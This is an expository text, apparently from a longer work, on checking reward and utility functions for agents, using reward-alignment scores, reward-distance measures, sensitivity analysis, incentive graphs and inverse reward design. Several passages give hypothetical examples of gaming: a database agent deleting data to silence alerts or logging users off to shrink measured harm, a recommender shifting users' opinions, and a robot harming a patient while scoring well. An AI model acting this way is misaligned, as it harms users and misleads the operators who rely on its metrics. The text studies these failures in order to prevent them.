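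### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants saw a ranking of 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories, supposedly from an expert, and then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions matched it better. Each person did this with the functions alone, with the functions and the score, and with the functions, the score, and a chart of the two rankings.

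When participants saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent with the score and 95 percent with both the score and the chart. The score raised the rate by about 28 percentage points, which the study reports as a 41 percent improvement relative to the starting rate. Nine of the 11 participants preferred having the score. Participants' rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measurement excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

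The test favoured the score in two ways. First, the researchers ranked the trajectories themselves instead of asking an expert. They ranked them by the number of steps without hunger, and used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. A real operator's ranking would contain mistakes, and the score would reproduce them. Second, most of the choices had a clear answer. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function avoided hunger for fewer than two steps in 200, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for the better one. Even so, more than half of the participants did no better than chance without the score, which suggests people find it hard to judge a reward function by reading it.

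### Tuning eight weights

Designers usually have to write a function rather than choose between two. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners this task in Lunar Lander, a simple simulator where a spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward function had eight weights, for things like distance to the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. This time a person, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of them.

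Every participant could see the returns that their weights gave to each pair of clips. Six also saw the score, updated after each change, and five did not. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final function and measured how often they touched down on the pad. The average was 0.63 for the group with the score and 0.20 for the group without it, after an average of 44 and 50 adjustments. The individual results are more informative than these averages:

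| Saw the score | Final score | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The average of the group without the score comes entirely from one person. If one more member had succeeded, the average would have been about 0.40. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04, one-sided test), but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the groups had only five and six people.

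In the table, the score is also only loosely related to the result. The three functions that scored at least 0.75 all did reasonably well, and the two with the lowest scores never landed on the pad. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the score was almost useless for predicting the result. A function that scored 0.68 failed every time, while one that scored 0.62 never failed.

Some failures may have come from the learning algorithm. The function that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. An untrained lander rarely earns such a reward, so it has little to learn from, even if the function describes the goal well. The score is more useful for finding gross errors. One participant who could not see the score submitted a function that gave 20 points for crashing, and this function scored 0.24.

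### Fitting weights to the score

Since people needed dozens of adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer search for the weights. The score itself is awkward to optimise because it changes only when a pair switches order, so most small adjustments have no effect. Their Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

average over pairs of y × tanh(α × [G(A) − G(B)])

Here y is 1 if the operator prefers trajectory A and −1 if they prefer B. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. If there are no ties, the result approaches the original score as α grows.

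Soft-TAC gives badly misranked pairs much less influence on the weights than the usual method of fitting a Bradley-Terry model does. Suppose the current weights rank a pair the wrong way round by 5 points. With the usual method, the pair has 99 percent of the maximum influence. With Soft-TAC and α = 1, it has about 0.02 percent. This helps if the operator clicked on the wrong clip. But the method cannot distinguish a wrong click from a correct answer that the weights badly contradict, so the only comparison that involves data loss could also have almost no effect.

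In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the usual method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. When the methods were fitted to comparisons that favoured faster laps, Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, while the usual method gave it 0.5. The resulting agents averaged 271 seconds per lap with Soft-TAC and 278 with the usual method.

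Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, mistaken answers do not change the best weights if people are more likely than not to answer each comparison correctly and some set of weights fits all the correct answers. A bias that leads most people to the same wrong answer violates the first condition.

### Distance from a known reward function

In some experiments, researchers know the true reward function and want to measure how far a learned one is from it. They could train an agent on the learned function and watch how it behaves, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that the agent can behave well even if the function ranks outcomes wrongly. Suppose a learned function ranks full service first, data loss second and degraded service last. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can achieve full service, but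 when a new fault makes that impossible, it chooses to lose the data rather than degrade the service.

Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any rewards based on a potential, by replacing each reward with:

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for situations and actions drawn at random. If a potential lowers the reward for leaving situation s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the effect. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of steps, and converts it into a distance:

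distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance between two functions is 0 if they differ only in scale or in rewards based on a potential, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposite. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls such a measure a pseudometric because two different functions can have a distance of 0.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return an agent loses by optimising the learned function. But the limit can be very loose. With 100 situations, three actions, a discount of 0.99 and an evenly spread sample, it can be as high as 48 million times the distance, multiplied by the size of the rewards, so the guarantee is useful only if the distance is almost exactly zero.

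EPIC also evaluates steps that can never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function was never trained on such a step, so its reward there is arbitrary and distorts the distance. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next situations that are at least nearly possible. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

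*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces the third measure, Standardised Reward Comparison, which ignores one more difference that cannot affect the agent's choices. Suppose a restart succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise loses data. One function gives 100 points for success and −1,000 for data loss, an average of −10. Another gives −10 for every restart, whatever happens. An agent behaves the same way with both, so their STARC distance is zero. EPIC treats them as different, which would be the better answer if the company later bought more reliable hardware, because the second function would still give −10 for each restart.

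To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. For each pair they calculated the regret, which is the true return an agent loses by optimising the wrong function.

| Measure | What it ignores | Needs a model or samples of the environment | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale and potentials | No | 0.778 |
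| DARD | Scale and potentials | Yes | 0.782 |
| STARC | Scale, potentials, and how an action's average reward is divided among its results | Yes | 0.856 |

STARC also has the strongest guarantee. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies identically, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret. But in large environments researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate for two equivalent functions was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates were still useful for comparing candidates, because they put four reward functions in the expected order of similarity to the true one.

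A designer who had the company's true utility function would give it to the agent, so in practice these distances are useful for comparing imperfect functions with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping functions that come from different methods or data, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. For example, two functions based on standard gambles could be close because both exaggerate the value of certainty.

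### A driving test for agents

Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether an existing agent is acceptable, not how it scores. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that can determine this and that any agent could take, like a driving test. They call an agent aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function.

Suppose, as before, that 100 user-minutes are worth 1.5 engineer-hours to the company, and that the only decisions the agent faces are whether to save them by calling an engineer for one hour and whether to save them by calling an engineer for two. The tester can present both decisions to the agent. If it would call the engineer for one hour but not for two, it always chooses correctly, and the tester doesn't need to know its exact weights.

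Brown and colleagues generalise this idea. For every situation, they compare the best action with each worse one and write down the condition the agent's weights must satisfy for it to prefer the best action. They then delete every condition that follows from the others and turn the rest into questions. In a small grid world with a goal, plain ground and water, two questions covered every situation. One tested whether the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other tested whether it would rather walk than enter the water.

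The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent maximises expected utility, answers according to its real utility function, and uses a weighted sum of the same attributes as the human. If the agent also gained utility from something the test doesn't cover, such as closing alerts, it could pass and still behave badly. If the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given situation, exact verification is impossible, because an agent that acts partly at random might do something else the next time.

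The human's weights must also be known or estimated. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues first learned them from comparisons. With a simulated human, one test classified every agent correctly using six questions chosen from 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72 percent.

### Why a high score does not limit the harm

An agent searches for the trajectory with the highest return rather than picking one at random from the operator's sample, so a single overrated trajectory can be enough to cause harm.

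Suppose the database agent can bring about any of 1,000 trajectories. The utility function ranks 999 of them exactly as the company does, but it puts the worst one first. In that trajectory, the agent deletes all the data to silence the alerts. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so the score for all pairs is 0.996, but the agent still deletes the data. If the operator ranks 12 trajectories chosen at random, there is a 98.8 percent chance that the deletion trajectory is not among them, in which case the score is 1.

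More comparisons help only to a limited extent. If the function agrees with the operators on all of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the designer can be about 95 percent confident that it misranks fewer than 1 percent of such pairs. The function in the example misranks only 0.2 percent, so it could pass this test. Skalse and colleagues note that such a test guarantees accuracy only for data like the test data, and that optimising the function leads the agent to different data.

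An agent can also behave perfectly when its utility function scores very badly. If the function ranks the best of the 1,000 trajectories first and all the others in reverse order, it scores −0.996, but the agent does exactly what the company wants until that trajectory becomes unavailable. The score measures agreement across the whole set of trajectories, but the harm depends on the few that the function ranks highest, so an operator looking for that harm has to examine the trajectories the agent would actually choose.

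## What do solving the model and watching the agent reveal?

Solving the influence diagram shows a designer which action the agent would choose in each situation and how close it would come to choosing another. The designer can also run the agent, watch what it does, and revise the utility function if they dislike the result. Both checks test the policy that the utility function produces, and that policy can go wrong even if the function ranks a sample of trajectories correctly.

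### How far can a number move?

Bielza and colleagues consider errors in experts' estimates inevitable and recommend sensitivity analysis to find the numbers whose errors would affect the result most. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) describes one common form, which finds the range over which a number can vary without changing the best action.

Suppose full service has a utility of 100, degraded service 90 and data loss L, and a restart has a 1 percent risk of losing the data. Restarting then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × L, or 99 + 0.01L, and leaving the database running has a utility of 90. The two are equal when L is −900. If the designer sets L to −1,000, the agent leaves the database running (90 against 89). If the designer sets it to −800, the agent restarts the database (91 against 90). The agent's action therefore depends on a choice between two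 values when few experts could say which is more accurate.

The crossing point depends on the risk:

| Risk of data loss | The choice changes when data loss is worth | Choice if it is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | −9,900 | Restart |
| 1 percent | −900 | Leave running |
| 10 percent | 0 | Leave running |

At a 10 percent risk, any negative number leads to the same choice, so the designer does not need a better estimate. At 0.1 percent, data loss would have to be almost ten times as bad as the designer thought before the agent should stop restarting. The designer needs to ask more questions only about the middle row.

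Even when a small change in a utility would switch the agent's choice, the wrong choice may lose little expected utility. If data loss is worth −800 and the designer wrote −1,000, the agent loses only 1 point each time it faces the 1 percent risk. But if the true value is −10,000 and the designer wrote −800, the agent restarts with an expected utility of −1 when it could have had 90. The designer should therefore calculate the loss at both ends of the plausible range, as well as the crossing point.

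The same method works for probabilities. With data loss at −1,000, the choice changes at the 0.9 percent limit calculated earlier, so estimates of 0.8 and 1 percent also lead to opposite actions. Checking records of past restarts may settle which estimate is closer with less effort than another interview about utilities.

Varying one number at a time can miss errors that change the decision only in combination. Nielsen and Jensen (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams*, therefore treat joint changes to several numbers as a separate problem. Suppose the designer has assigned 90 to degraded service and −500 to data loss, but the true values could be as high as 93 for degraded service and as low as −800 for data loss. At a 1 percent risk of data loss, the agent restarts the database because restarting has an expected utility of 94, against 90 for leaving it running. Restarting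 would still be the better choice if only the value for degraded service were wrong (94 against 93) or only the value for data loss (91 against 90). If both are wrong, the agent should leave the database running (91 against 93).

Large diagrams need a faster method than solving the model again for every change. IctNeo, the jaundice model, has 5,400 utilities. For a fixed policy, raising an outcome's utility by one point raises the expected utility by the probability of reaching that outcome. The designer can therefore skip the utilities of many outcomes that the policy almost never reaches, but not those of outcomes like data loss, where the utility could be wrong by an enormous amount. *Three New Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Influence Diagrams*, by Bhattacharjya and Shachter, uses a form of the diagram that gives these rates of change for every number at once. Its methods also show how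 the choice depends on the operator's aversion to risk.

A sensitivity analysis can only vary numbers that are in the model. If the other department's reports have no utility node, varying those numbers will not show that the agent ignores the reports.

### Turning the model back into rules

An expert who cannot judge 5,400 utilities may still be able to judge the advice they produce. *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* (Lehner and Sadigh, 2013), a 1993 paper that went online later, provides a way to extract that advice as a short set of rules. The method turns an influence diagram into a default tree, where each point gives either a decision or the next piece of evidence to look at.

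Suppose a fault appears at 11:00 in 80 percent of cases and at 16:45 in the rest. It is mild in 90 percent of cases, wasting 1 percent of people's time, and severe in the rest, wasting 25 percent. As in the earlier comparison, which ignored the risk to the data, the agent can restart at once and interrupt 200 people for five minutes, or wait until 17:00 and interrupt nobody.

The method starts with the best single decision for all cases. Restarting at once takes up 1,000 user-minutes, and waiting takes up 1,979 on average, so the first tree is "restart". The method then calculates how much each piece of evidence would improve the tree. Checking the severity of the fault would save 376 user-minutes on average, because the agent could wait if the fault is mild, and checking the time would save 180. The method therefore adds severity to the tree and repeats the calculation. The only improvement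 left is to wait if a severe fault appears at 16:45, which saves 250 user-minutes in 2 percent of cases, or 5 on average. A designer who wants simple rules can leave that out.

| Procedure | Average user-minutes lost per fault |
|---|---|
| Always wait until 17:00 (the expert's rule) | 1,979 |
| Always restart at once | 1,000 |
| Restart at once if the fault is severe, otherwise wait | 624 |
| The same, but also wait if it is 16:45 | 619 |

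The table also shows that, according to the model, the expert's rule of never restarting in working hours wastes about 1,360 more user-minutes per fault than the best policy. Bhattacharjya and Shachter's methods include this type of comparison, between the model's best strategy and one the operator would rather follow.

Lehner and Sadigh mention other tests for a set of rules, including whether the rules are consistent and cover every case. The expert's own rules are inconsistent, since "restart a failing database" and "never restart in working hours" contradict each other when a database is failing at 11:00. A default tree meets both tests because it gives exactly one decision in every case.

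If the expert objects to restarting at 11:00, the designer has to find out why. For a severe fault, the model compares 1,000 user-minutes for a restart with 18,000 for waiting. There are several possible explanations:

- The utility may be wrong. People might lose unsaved work in an interruption, so five minutes without the database could be much worse than five minutes of slow work. This would justify waiting only if an interrupted minute were more than 18 times as bad as a minute lost to slowness.
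- A probability may be wrong. Some restarts might fail and leave everyone without the database until 17:00, which would take up 72,000 user-minutes. Waiting would be better if more than about 24 percent of restarts failed in this way.
- The rule may be poor, or out of date. If a restart used to take two hours, it would have taken up 24,000 user-minutes, and the expert would have been right to wait.

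The designer can ask the expert about each of these separately. In the apple orchard study, it was the expert who changed his mind. Agreement is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel. A designer who sets the risk of data loss at half its true value and the harm at twice its true value will get much the same rules as one who gets both right.

The method does not always find the best tree of a given size, because it adds whatever evidence helps most at each step, and that evidence may become useless once two later pieces are in the tree. Lehner and Sadigh also describe a version that looks several steps ahead, but the computation grows quickly. If each piece of evidence has three possible values, looking four steps ahead means processing the diagram 81 times for every addition. They left open how large a nearly optimal tree has to be. They wanted to give human teams rules to follow under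 time pressure, so they did not test whether experts can find faults in a utility function by reading such a tree.

### Which variables does the agent gain by controlling?

The agent may have a reason to influence something the operators want it to leave alone, and the compiled rules may not show this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for such a reason that needs only the graph, not the probabilities or utilities. The test requires each arrow in the graph to stand for cause and effect, which is not true of every influence diagram.

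They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its expected utility depends on the influence that its decision has through X. For diagrams with a single decision, they prove that such an incentive is possible if and only if the arrows form a path:

decision → … → X → … → utility

The agent cannot influence X if no path leads from the decision to X, and it gains nothing from influencing X if no path leads from X to a utility node. An incentive is "possible" if it exists for some set of numbers consistent with the graph, though it may be absent for others.

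Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may gain by changing what the user thinks. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that provoke strong emotions could raise the click rate. The user's original opinions affect clicks too, but the system has no incentive to control them because its decision comes too late to change them.

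Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the utility. The system now earns utility from the clicks that a separate model predicts, based on the user's original preferences. It still gains by choosing posts the user would like, but changing the user's opinions no longer affects its utility. The prediction must exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. The posts may still change people's opinions as a side effect, because the new design only removes the benefit to the system.

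A designer can apply the same test to the database diagram by listing every variable on a path from the decision to a utility node and asking the operators whether they want the agent to control it. Interrupted user-minutes is on the list, as it should be. The number of people connected is not on the list because the designer drew no arrow to it from the decision, but the diagram needs that arrow if the agent has permission to disconnect users. The agent could log everyone off just before a restart. The restart would then interrupt nobody, and the measured harm would be almost zero.

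The test's results therefore depend on the graph being right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to know the causal structure, though some of it follows from how the designer built the agent. They also point out that the test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A path through the users' connections might be worth a fraction of a point or might determine everything the agent does, and the designer needs the numbers or an experiment to find out which.

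### Tuning rewards by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, most designers skip this analysis and watch a trained agent instead. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had used trial and error to refine their latest reward function. Eighteen had judged the function by watching the agent after training, and only two had scored example trajectories. The driving audit by Knox and colleagues had also found trial and error in all eight teams that described their process.

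Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether this overfits the reward function to the designer's learning algorithm, so that the function works less well with others. They used the Hungry-Thirsty grid world, where an agent must drink before it can eat. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained agents on thousands of reward functions, ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger, and repeated this with different learning settings. If the same functions did well under every setting, Kendall's tau-b, which measures how closely two rankings agree, would be close to 1.

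| What the researchers changed | Reward functions | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The rankings had almost nothing in common. With one function, the agent spent about 139,000 of a possible million steps without hunger when it learned with an algorithm called DDQN, but only about 15,000 with another called A2C. Some of this disagreement comes from how fast the agents learned rather than how badly they behaved at the end of training, because the score covers the whole training period. Changing the discount also changes what the agent maximises. But the usual practice is still unreliable, because a designer who watches one agent learn cannot tell these effects apart either.

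The second experiment involved 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, from four American universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could watch any agent they had trained, see graphs of its progress, and try again. They received $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best.

Only 47 percent of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy solved the task in every layout of the grid. The other 53 percent had specified the wrong task, so even a perfect learning algorithm would have failed in some layouts. These errors were easy to miss because many functions failed only when the food and water were far apart. When the two were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the functions were correct. Each newly trained agent received one of 12 layouts at random, and participants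 tried about four functions on average, so most of the final functions had probably been tested in only a few layouts.

The usual cause was that participants rated each situation separately. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty best, followed by hungry only, thirsty only and both, and assigned them rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step, even though it is hungry. If it leaves to find food, it may become thirsty on the way and receive −1 per step until it gets back. Its best policy under these rewards is to keep drinking and never eat. Of all participants, 83 percent rated situations in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

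Booth and colleagues also found overfitting in 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent) who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Each of the 15 had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, a DDQN agent spent about 138,000 steps without hunger using the discarded function and about 1,000 using the submitted one.

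The 68 percent figure depends on a fairly loose definition, since a difference of four steps per 200-step episode was enough to count. The researchers also did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings in this comparison. The result therefore shows that trial and error often led people away from a function that would have worked better with other algorithms or settings, but not that the submitted function was the best for the algorithm they had used. The study also covers only one small task. The evidence that people specified the wrong task is stronger, because the researchers calculated the best policy for each function without relying on a learning algorithm.

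Of the participants, 97 percent added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain goal of avoiding hunger. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two functions: one that defines the task, and another that helps a particular algorithm learn it. The designer can then tune the second as much as necessary and judge the agent by the first. Changing the algorithm is also a useful test. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, 2023) reports experiments in which reward functions learned from data failed when a new agent was trained on the finished function, and recommends more evaluations of this type.

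### Automating the revisions

Language models can now do the tuning. In a typical system, a model writes several reward functions as short programs, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such systems under the same conditions. Most of the systems ran each search for five rounds, with eight reward functions per round. The tasks were simulated robotics problems such as opening a drawer, walking, and helping a patient.

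The researchers tested 30 design choices from earlier systems and their own ideas, such as adding advice on reward design to the prompt. On nine tasks, only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward function during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- choosing between reward functions by whether the policy completed the task
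- showing the model the last four turns of the search

For the other 26, the effects were small or uncertain, so some of them may still help on other tasks. Combining a few simple choices produced two systems that outperformed the published ones. Better tuning therefore raises benchmark scores, but most people's intuitions about how to tune were unreliable.

More revision did not bring the reward functions closer to the reference reward that comes with each benchmark. The researchers measured this with EPIC, the distance that ignores scale and potentials. On ten simple robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten. Functions closer to the reference did not train better policies either. Later rounds seem mainly to have adjusted the weights of existing terms, which would not correct a missing attribute.

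High scores also did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. Nine of the 67 policies for walking and crawling scored above 75 percent on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the problem lies at least partly in the reference reward and not solely in the learning algorithm.

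In another case, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on the same benchmark's separate measure of what patients prefer.

The ratings have limits because both raters were authors of the study. They did not know which system had produced a clip, but they knew what the study was about. They agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) and less well about naturalness (0.54). Still, most people would reject the scratching robot without needing a larger panel of raters. Across all the tasks, the raters judged that 75 clips showed a completed task and that only 11 of these were very unnatural, so the walking and crawling results do not represent robotics as a whole.

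### What observation misses

A video does not show the force on the patient's arm. The raters' judgments of completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores on the robot-arm tasks, where an observer can see whether a drawer is open, but at 0.36 on the tasks that involved helping a patient, partly because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, did no better as a judge. Its ratings of the most successful policies were further from the benchmark scores than the human ratings, so automated observation was least reliable for the policies a designer would be most likely to use.

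Rare events are also hard to observe, because many restarts can pass without one. If a restart loses data once in 1,000 times, an operator who watches 100 restarts has a 90 percent chance of seeing no loss. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 restarts without a loss, which would take nearly 58 years at one restart a week.

An operator also cannot infer the agent's utilities from its ordinary behaviour. An agent will restart if the risk of data loss is below 0.91 percent when it values that loss at −1,000, or below 1.11 percent when it values it at −800. Agents with these two utilities behave identically unless the risk falls between those limits. With a solved diagram, the designer can enter a risk of 1 percent and see what each agent would do, without waiting for such a fault to occur.

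A more general problem is that designers check a reward function in the settings they think of, but the agent will meet others, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for finding settings that are likely to expose a bad reward function. Harder settings don't always expose such flaws. In one case, the method found that the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which a standard measure of difficulty rated as easy. With a simulated designer, the method led to better reward functions than choosing settings at random or by difficulty.

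If the designer revises the utility function's weights after each bad run until the database agent handles ten recorded faults well, its success on those ten is no longer good evidence that it will handle the next one. The designer should set some recorded faults aside and test the agent on them only after the function is final.

Some harms have to be measured separately, whatever the setting. An agent that restores service quickly but damages a few old records will look excellent on a chart of response times, and it may be months before anyone opens those records. The company would have to compare the records with a backup after each restart to notice the damage.

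## What protects operators when the utility function is still wrong?

Checks will miss some errors in a utility function, so researchers have designed agents that should do less harm when the function is wrong. Most of these designs treat the written utility function as evidence about what the operators want. The agent considers a set of candidate utility functions and either looks for an action acceptable under all of them or asks for help.

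### Choosing with a range of utilities

Suppose full service has a utility of 100 and degraded service 90, but the designer knows only that the utility of data loss is between −1,000 and −100. A restart has a 1 percent risk of losing the data and otherwise restores full service, so its expected utility is between 89 and 98. Leaving the database running in its degraded state has a utility of 90. The best action changes within the range, so sensitivity analysis cannot settle the choice.

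| Action | If data loss is worth −1,000 | If data loss is worth −100 | Worst value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 89 | 98 | 89 | 1 |
| Leave running | 90 | 90 | 90 | 8 |

Two cautious rules lead to different choices here. The worst-case rule picks the action with the highest worst value, so the agent leaves the database running. The minimax-regret rule picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, where an action's regret under a candidate is the difference between its value and the value of the best action under that candidate. Restarting has a regret of at most 1 and leaving the database running has a regret of up to 8, so under this rule the agent restarts.

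The agent could also average over the candidate utility functions. If every value in the range is equally likely, restarting is worth 93.5, so the agent restarts. Averaging adds no caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it gives the same choices as using the mean utility function, which here values data loss at −550.

The cautious rules depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the designer moved the lower end from −1,000 to below −1,700, the regret of restarting could exceed 8, and the minimax-regret rule would also leave the database running.

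They also depend on the zero point and unit the designer chooses for each candidate's utilities. Subtracting 20 from every utility in one candidate does not change its ranking of the actions. But if the designer does this to the candidate in which data loss is worth −100, restarting is worth 78 and leaving the database running 70. Restarting then has the higher worst value, so the worst-case choice switches to restarting. Such shifts do not affect regret, but multiplying all the utilities in the other candidate by 10 would raise the regret of restarting to 10 and reverse the minimax-regret choice. The designer therefore has to put all candidates on a common scale, for instance by giving full and degraded service the same two values in every candidate.

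### Inferring what the designer meant

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, derives the candidates from the written reward function and the situations the designer had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in those situations:

P(written function given true function) is proportional to e^(β × V)

V is the average true reward that an agent would earn by following the written function in the designer's situations. A higher β means a more skilful designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true function from the written one.

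Suppose the designer chose between two functions, and β is 1. Under candidate X, the chosen function leads to behaviour worth 3 points more than the alternative, so the designer would have chosen it with probability 0.95. Under candidate Y, that behaviour is worth 3 points less, so the probability is 0.05. If X and Y were equally likely at first, X now has probability 0.95.

The inference works differently for attributes that played no part in the designer's situations. Suppose the designer tested the database agent only on nights when the other department ran no reports. Any value for the reports would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the written function gives no evidence about whether the reports matter. An agent that takes the function literally values them at zero. An agent using inverse reward design considers a high value as likely as it did before seeing the function,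 so a cautious one avoids stopping the reports.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. On the test maps, 5 percent of the squares were lava, which the simulated designer had never considered. A robot that followed the stated reward literally sometimes took a short cut through the lava. The robot with inverse reward design went around it, because the training map contained no evidence that lava was safe.

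In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. After training, lava looked like the target to the first sensor and like grass to the second. The written function relied on the first sensor, so the literal robot could mistake lava for the target and go there. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

The hardest versions gave the robot 50 numbers for each square and no label for lava. Inverse reward design still helped when the reward depended directly on these numbers. Both the literal robot and the robot using inverse reward design did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The other robot did worse because it had to learn from paths planned on the classifier's labels, which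 are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

These robots chose a path by its worst case over a sample of candidate utility functions, so they avoided everything unfamiliar and would have done so even if it were valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be more useful to ask the designer about the uncertain cases. The inference also needs a candidate close to the true function, and it treats the designer's errors as random. The experiments used no human designers, whose errors might be systematic.

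### Getting more evidence from the designer

A designer usually writes one function for all situations at once, and a change that fixes one situation often spoils another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate function for each situation. Their method treats each function as independent evidence and multiplies the probabilities:

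P(true function given all written functions) is proportional to P(true function) × P(written function 1 given true function) × P(written function 2 given true function) × …

The database could have one utility function for a daytime fault with 200 people connected and another for a night-time fault while the reports are running, and neither would have to work for the other case.

In two online studies, 30 people set weights for a grid world and 60 set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person, a vase and a table. Writing separate functions took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing a single one, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8 percent less regret in new situations. Participants also found separate functions easier to write.

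The advantage was smaller over a wider range of grid worlds (25.7 percent less time and 43.6 percent less regret). The method worked best when each situation contained three or four of the five relevant features, because with all five, each separate function was as hard to write as a joint one, and with only two, the trade-offs were easy with either approach. Situations in which many weights produced the right behaviour were quick to finish but revealed less about the true function.

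Participants saw the correct path on the screen and only had to find weights that reproduced it. The studies therefore show that people translate known behaviour into numbers more easily when they work in small pieces, but a designer often has to work out the correct behaviour too. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the candidates, so the agent's remaining uncertainty did not make it more careful.

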